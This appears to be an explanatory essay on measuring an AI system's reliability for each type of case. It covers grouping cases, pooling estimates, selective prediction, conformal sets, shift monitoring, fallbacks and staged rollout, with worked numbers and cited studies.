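A display of a system's record on each type of case needs figures. The operator can produce them by naming the types, counting the cases and failures in each, and deciding how much weight to give the general record when a type has few cases. The operator then needs a way to check whether a new input resembles the cases in the record, and a fallback for when it doesn't.

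### Name the types before looking at errors

The operator should write down the types before seeing where the errors fall, basing them on features that probably affect difficulty, such as where an input comes from. Someone who searches the errors for patterns will find some that are due to chance. Suppose a system is 98% accurate on each of 20 types, and the record holds ten cases of each. There is a 28% chance that at least one type will have two or more failures and look no better than 80% accurate.

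Errors can still suggest a new type of case, but the operator then needs fresh cases to test it. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways of grouping requests that would make it possible to prove a system reliable on as much of its work as possible. In simulations where they knew the true error rates, the best grouping let the system answer 15.7 percentage points more of the requests than groups of equal size did. The gain shrank to 0.5 points when they estimated the error rates from limited data and used the same data to build and choose the grouping. In separate simulations, where they chose between groupings using data they had set aside, the gain was 6.0 points.

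The grouping that looks best statistically may also mix cases that an operator needs to keep separate. One dataset sorts requests into 18 everyday scenarios. Requiring each group to stay within one scenario cut the share of requests the system could answer by 17 to 25 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable if a group, such as a category of patient, needs its own figure for legal or ethical reasons.

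### Count cases and failures

The cases that people check should be a random sample of each type. In practice, people often check a case because someone complained about it. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of this kind of selection on 68,371 chatbot replies that users had rated. They sampled rejected replies at about twice the rate of other replies, then calculated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. Adding more ratings did not remove the error, and the true value fell outside the 95% margin of error far more than 5% of the time.

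Repeated runs of the same task don't count as new cases either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 because the test covers only 20 tasks.

If human grading is expensive, a second AI model can grade every case while people grade a random sample to correct it:

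estimate = average machine grade on all cases + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the sample

The sample removes any consistent bias in the machine's grades, but a poor grader adds noise. Kawano and colleagues used a version of this method to estimate a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, checking a tenth of the answers. The typical error was 8.2 points when they used the checked answers alone. It fell to 7.4 when they also predicted each result from how many earlier models had got the question right, but rose to about 10.6 when they used a single weak model's answers instead. A version that sets from the data how much to rely on the predictions avoided most of this increase.

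### Decide how much the general record says about a new type

Suppose a company uses a system to sort customer emails by what the customer wants. It is 98% accurate overall. Last week the company launched a new product, and the system correctly sorted six of the first ten emails about it.

The company could ignore the new type and use the overall figure for everything. As *SureMap* (2024) explains, that estimate is biased unless all types are equally accurate, but it is much less noisy than a score based on a few cases. Pooling is a compromise between the two:

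estimate = (successes on the type + m × general accuracy) / (cases of the type + m)

Here m is the weight given to the general record, measured in number of cases. If m is 20, the estimate is (6 + 19.6) / 30, or 85%. If m is 2, the estimate is (6 + 1.96) / 12, or 66%.

The right m depends on how much accuracy varies between types. If every type is within a point or two of the average, four failures in ten were probably bad luck. If some types are far below it, this may be another of them. The formula comes from a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, which *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies to AI test scores. In that model,

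m = g × (1 − g) / V − 1

where g is the average accuracy of the types and V is the variance of their true accuracies. With g at 98%, an m of 20 means that accuracies have a standard deviation of about 3 points. An m of 2 means about 8 points. (Strictly, g is an average over types, so it can be well below the overall accuracy if a few easy types supply most of the cases.)

The company can estimate V from its other types by measuring the spread of their scores and subtracting the spread expected from chance. The new type also provides a little evidence, since four or more failures in ten cases would happen about 1.9% of the time if m is 2 but only 0.2% if m is 20.

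*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method on language models. The method combined a model's score on each topic with a prediction based on other topics, giving the score more weight when it was more precise. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error was 30% lower than with the topic's score alone and 20% lower than with the prediction alone. This pooling helped most on topics with few questions. On one collection of writing tasks, where the topics' scores were already very precise, it was slightly worse than those scores alone. In medicine, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) mentions evidence from identical drug trials that pooling can predict results for groups of patients better than standard methods.

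Kawano and colleagues found that pulling the estimate for each type of task towards the overall average barely helped, but pulling it towards related types and a prediction based on the task type's difficulty cut the typical error from 8.2 points to 5.9. The company should therefore compare the new emails with those about earlier product launches, if it has them, rather than with all emails.

Pooling can also make an estimate worse. By a result in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), replacing a type's own score with the average helps only if

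(true accuracy on the type − average)² < variance of the type's own score

With ten cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the left side is 0.0064 and the right side is 0.0090, so using the average would help. With a true accuracy of 60%, the left side is 0.144 and the right side is 0.024, so using the average would do harm. Heavy pooling hides the types of case with accuracy far below the rest, the ones the operator most needs to find.

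The company may not need to choose a value of m. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a paper on health data, uses a rule that admits a group only if it is likely enough to meet a preset threshold. Suppose the company requires 90% accuracy. The probability that the new type meets this is about 25% if m is 20 and 2% if m is 2. Both are far too low, so people should sort these emails for now.

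For a type with no cases, the formula returns 98% whatever the value of m. That number contains no information about the type, so the operator should treat the type as untested.

### Stop splitting before the types are empty

Splitting the record into narrower types makes the cases within each type more alike but leaves fewer of them. If a record of 1,000 patients is split by five hospitals, four age bands, three routes of admission and two shifts, the 120 resulting groups have an average of about eight patients each.

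Priye and colleagues calculated how many cases it takes to have an 80% chance of showing that a system's error rate is at most 10%. If the true rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 cases. With 50 groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in all, because more groups mean more chances of a false pass, so the test has to be stricter. If the true rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases, because it is harder to show that an error rate is below 10% when it is only just below.

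Regression can help with small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that it gives reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. But *Model-based metrics* (2021) says, "There is no substitute for better data". A sensible rule is to split a type only if the two parts might need different treatment and each would have enough cases to show whether they do.

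### Let the system decline to answer

Even within a type of case that a system handles well, some cases are harder than others. With selective prediction, the system declines to answer any case where its confidence, or another reliability score, falls below a threshold. Its precision is the share of its answers that are right, and its coverage is the share of cases it answers.

An operator can prove a minimum precision with a fresh random sample of labelled cases. The operator fixes the threshold, counts the errors among the cases the system would have answered, and calculates the highest error rate consistent with that count. The system may answer on its own only if that rate is within the limit. For a limit of 10% at 95% confidence, the operator needs 29 answers with no errors, or 46 with one. The proof holds if future cases come from the same source as the sample and the operator chose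 the scores, the types and the order for testing thresholds before drawing the sample.

A high precision target can leave the system able to answer few requests. Priye and colleagues tested an AI agent that chose the right software tool for a request 83% of the time. It could answer 79% of requests with a precision target of 80%, but only 17% with a target of 90%.

Coverage, the share of cases a system answers, also depends on how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high. An operator should therefore check which kinds of people or cases a system declines.

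Even if the scores were reliable on past cases, they may not be reliable on new ones. Image classifiers, for instance, stay overconfident on subtypes they haven't seen. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) had language models judge whether programs were correct, then tested ways to predict which of those verdicts were right. One method, which used a model's internal state, had an AUC (the chance that a right verdict scores higher than a wrong one) of 0.70 on the programming test it was trained on and 0.48 on another, slightly worse than chance. When only the programming language changed, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

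### Check whether an input is unfamiliar

Another approach is to look for inputs unlike those in the track record. Many detectors use the same model that does the task. They either measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation or check whether the model is uncertain.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a model's uncertainty nor an input's distance from the training data, as the model represents it, measures unfamiliarity. A model can be trained to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes a dog from both. If the dog shares the features that the model uses to recognize trucks, the model may confidently label it a truck. Yet the model might be very uncertain about a blurry vehicle from its training data. In one test, they trained a network on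 aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, because the network represented dogs much like cats.

In a larger test, using only the most relevant internal features improved this type of detector by more than ten points on average. But finding those features required examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse on others. *AP-OOD* (2026) also acknowledges that good results on particular test sets may not show a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that for language models it is hard even to say what counts as unfamiliar, because they learn from such broad collections of web text.

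An unfamiliar input also isn't necessarily harder than a familiar one. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at detecting errors. If such a detector flags a case, that is a reason to pass the case on, but the lack of a flag is not a reason to trust the answer. Facts about a case, such as which hospital it came from, are often a better check. If the system's track record includes no cases from that hospital, a detector doesn't have to infer that from the patient's data.

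### Give a set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model and needs only a sample of labelled cases that played no part in training. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the basic method. With 99 labelled emails and a simple choice of score, it goes as follows:

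1. For each email, take 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right category. A high score means the right answer looked unlikely.
2. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new email, include every category whose score is 0.85 or less, meaning every category to which the system gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the system gives a new email a 60% chance of being about a refund, 25% of being a complaint and 10% of being a cancellation, the set is "refund or complaint". The guarantee holds if the new email and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 emails is equally likely. The new email's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

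The 90% is an average over all cases, so it has the same weakness as aggregate accuracy. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that has memorized 90% of the cases it will meet and fails on all the others. Its sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, yet they are useless for every new case. An operator can run the method separately for each type of case. A 90% guarantee then requires at least nine labelled cases of each type. With fewer, the set has to include every possible answer because the record is too short to rule any out.

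### Audit an old model with fresh labels

When conditions have changed, the operator can label some recent cases to find out where the old model now fails. Zhou and colleagues split these cases in half. They train a small "audit" model on the first half to predict whether the old model's answer is right, which is easier than retraining the old model. They then use the audit model's predictions on the second half to build conformal sets. If the old model answers yes and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the method treats the case as 70% yes and 30% no.

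The average guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor, because the second half of the data corrects for it. In experiments, the method's sets contained the right answer on hard cases much more reliably than the sets from earlier methods. Another version of the method gives separate guarantees for the cases that the audit model classifies as easy and those it classifies as hard. These guarantees carry over to truly easy or hard cases only to the extent that the audit model sorts them correctly.

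This approach doesn't require knowing what kind of shift occurred, so it can also handle a change in how inputs relate to answers. But the recent cases have to come from the conditions the system now faces, and another change would require new labels.

### Reweight the record when the mix changes

If only the mix of cases has changed, the old record can be repaired without new labels. Each old case gets the weight

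weight = share of its type in the new mix / share of its type in the old mix

In the example from the first section, unusual cases rose from 2% to 40% of the work. Each old unusual case therefore gets a weight of 20, and each routine case a weight of 0.61. The weighted accuracy is 77.4%, the correct figure for the new mix, but the estimate is less precise because 200 unusual cases now carry 40% of the weight. The 10,000 old cases give about as much precision as 1,200 equally weighted cases, according to a standard formula, (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

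Reweighting can't correct for a change in the right answer to the same input. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis while its patients stay the same, every weight is 1, so the calculation returns the old accuracy even if that figure is now wrong.

Priye and colleagues tested both kinds of change on a model that sorts requests to a digital assistant. They set its threshold to guarantee 90% precision, then raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of its categories, to 30%.

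| Response to the new mix | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 0.753 | not given |
| Reweight, using the true shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweight, using estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Reweighting by the exact new shares restored the guarantee, but the model then left more than half of the requests unanswered. Operators rarely know those shares exactly, though. With estimated shares, the model answered more requests but missed its 90% target.

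The second kind of change left the requests the same but turned some of the model's confident right answers into errors. Reweighting therefore had no shift in the requests to correct. When the change affected 5% of these answers, setting a new threshold with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, with a coverage of 0.517. When it affected 10%, no threshold passed the test, and the model had to stop answering.

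### Watch for harmful changes

An operator can respond to a change only after noticing it, and small changes are hard to detect in small samples. Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that looked for problems at regular intervals, with labels for 5% of the requests. When the change affected 2.5% of confident right answers, the monitor detected it within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Among 100 labelled answers, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% means two or three extra errors, which often occur by chance.

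Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more out of a few human labels by adding machine labels to them, with the same kind of correction as in the grading formula above. Their monitor raises an alarm when

lowest plausible error rate since launch > highest plausible original error rate + tolerance

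The tolerance prevents alarms over changes too small to matter, and the method limits the chance of a false alarm however long the monitor runs, but not the chance of missing a problem. The rule also uses the average error rate since launch, so a late failure takes time to show. If a system has a 5% error rate for 90 days and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 30 days to reach 10%. An operator with a tolerance of five points would wait at least that long for an alarm, unless the average restarts regularly.

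Monitors that use no labels for the new cases can react sooner, but they don't reliably distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets. The change in the data cut the model's accuracy by more than about five points in seven datasets and did little or no damage in the other seven. Three detectors caught most of the harmful changes almost every time, but they also raised an alarm at most of the harmless ones, so their alarms gave operators little indication of whether a change was harmful.

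Their own method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new cases while staying right on known ones. If the model can do both easily, the new cases probably differ from the old. With the better of two versions, the method caught six of the seven harmful changes at least 99% of the time. It raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the harmless ones, but nearly always raised a false alarm on bank marketing data and on diabetes patients. These results slightly overstate how well the method works, because the team tuned it using examples of the changes. With one fixed setting, it did about as well on average.

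Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this kind can be perfect. The monitor reacts to any change in the inputs, but a change does harm only if it brings more of the cases that the model gets wrong. They also exclude concept shift from what their method aims to detect, because the inputs can look exactly the same when it happens. Some regular labelling is therefore unavoidable, yet hospitals have little guidance on it. The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources. Two-thirds were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations, and only one was a guideline.

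### Choose the fallback in advance

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided what happens next. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticizes recent detection methods for leaving this out. The operator should hand a type of case to the fallback when

(system's error rate − fallback's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of handing over

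Suppose the email company's staff sort 5% of emails wrongly, and an error costs 20 times as much as handing an email to them. At the estimated 66% accuracy on the new product, the system sorts 34% of emails wrongly, so handing one over prevents 0.34 − 0.05 = 0.29 errors on average and is worth 0.29 × 20 = 5.8 times its cost. At the estimated 85%, it is still worth about twice its cost. On ordinary emails the system makes fewer errors than the staff, so handing them over would increase both errors and costs.

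The staff's 5% is an average too. If the product is also new to them, they may do worse than usual, and the company may need to train them first. A second AI model is a weak fallback if it learned from the same data, since it may fail on the same cases. A person who only approves the system's answers is a weaker safeguard than one who does the work, because people check less carefully when a system is usually right.

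The fallback also needs enough capacity on bad days. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a day and has staff to handle the 100 that the system usually passes on. If the mix changes and coverage falls to 0.455, as in the test with 30% out-of-scope requests, the system will pass on 545 requests a day. The company will then have to let customers wait, lower its standard or turn requests away, and it should decide which in advance.

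### Expand in stages

The simplest way to handle an untested type of case is to not use the system on cases of that type. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may work its operational design domain. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving set such a limit. Setting a limit doesn't require an estimate of accuracy on the excluded cases, but the system or its operator has to recognize when conditions leave the permitted range. The limit also doesn't guarantee good performance inside that range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that has failed to learn one traffic sign.

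To lift a limit, the operator needs results on the excluded type of case, which normal use can't provide while the limit is in place. A trial run in which nobody acts on the system's answers, like the silent tests of the sepsis model, can provide them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, discuss such "silent trials" as a way for hospitals to get the local evidence that medical AI often lacks. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that qualified, which differed widely even in what they called the practice. Silent trials have no formal guidelines yet, which Lana Tikhomirov, one of the reviewers, called "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

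After a silent trial, the operator can let the system act with a person approving each answer, then let it act alone with random checks, and then extend it to more types of cases. The rule of three from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much time each step takes. Suppose 20 emails about the new product arrive each week, and a person needs ten minutes to grade one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure | Time | Grading work |
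|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 weeks | 10 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 15 weeks | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | nearly 3 years | 500 hours |

Even a good system will often fail such a test. A system that fails once in 200 cases meets the 1% standard, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. Allowing a few failures in a larger sample makes a good system less likely to fail the test, but takes even longer.

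Waiting leads to more errors if the system is better than the fallback. If the system would sort 2% of the new emails wrongly and staff would sort 5% wrongly, a 15-week trial on 300 emails causes about nine extra errors. If the system would sort 34% wrongly, as the lower estimate suggests, the trial prevents about 87. A long trial therefore makes sense for the new product, but a few weeks of random checks may be enough for a type of email that closely resembles those the system already handles well.
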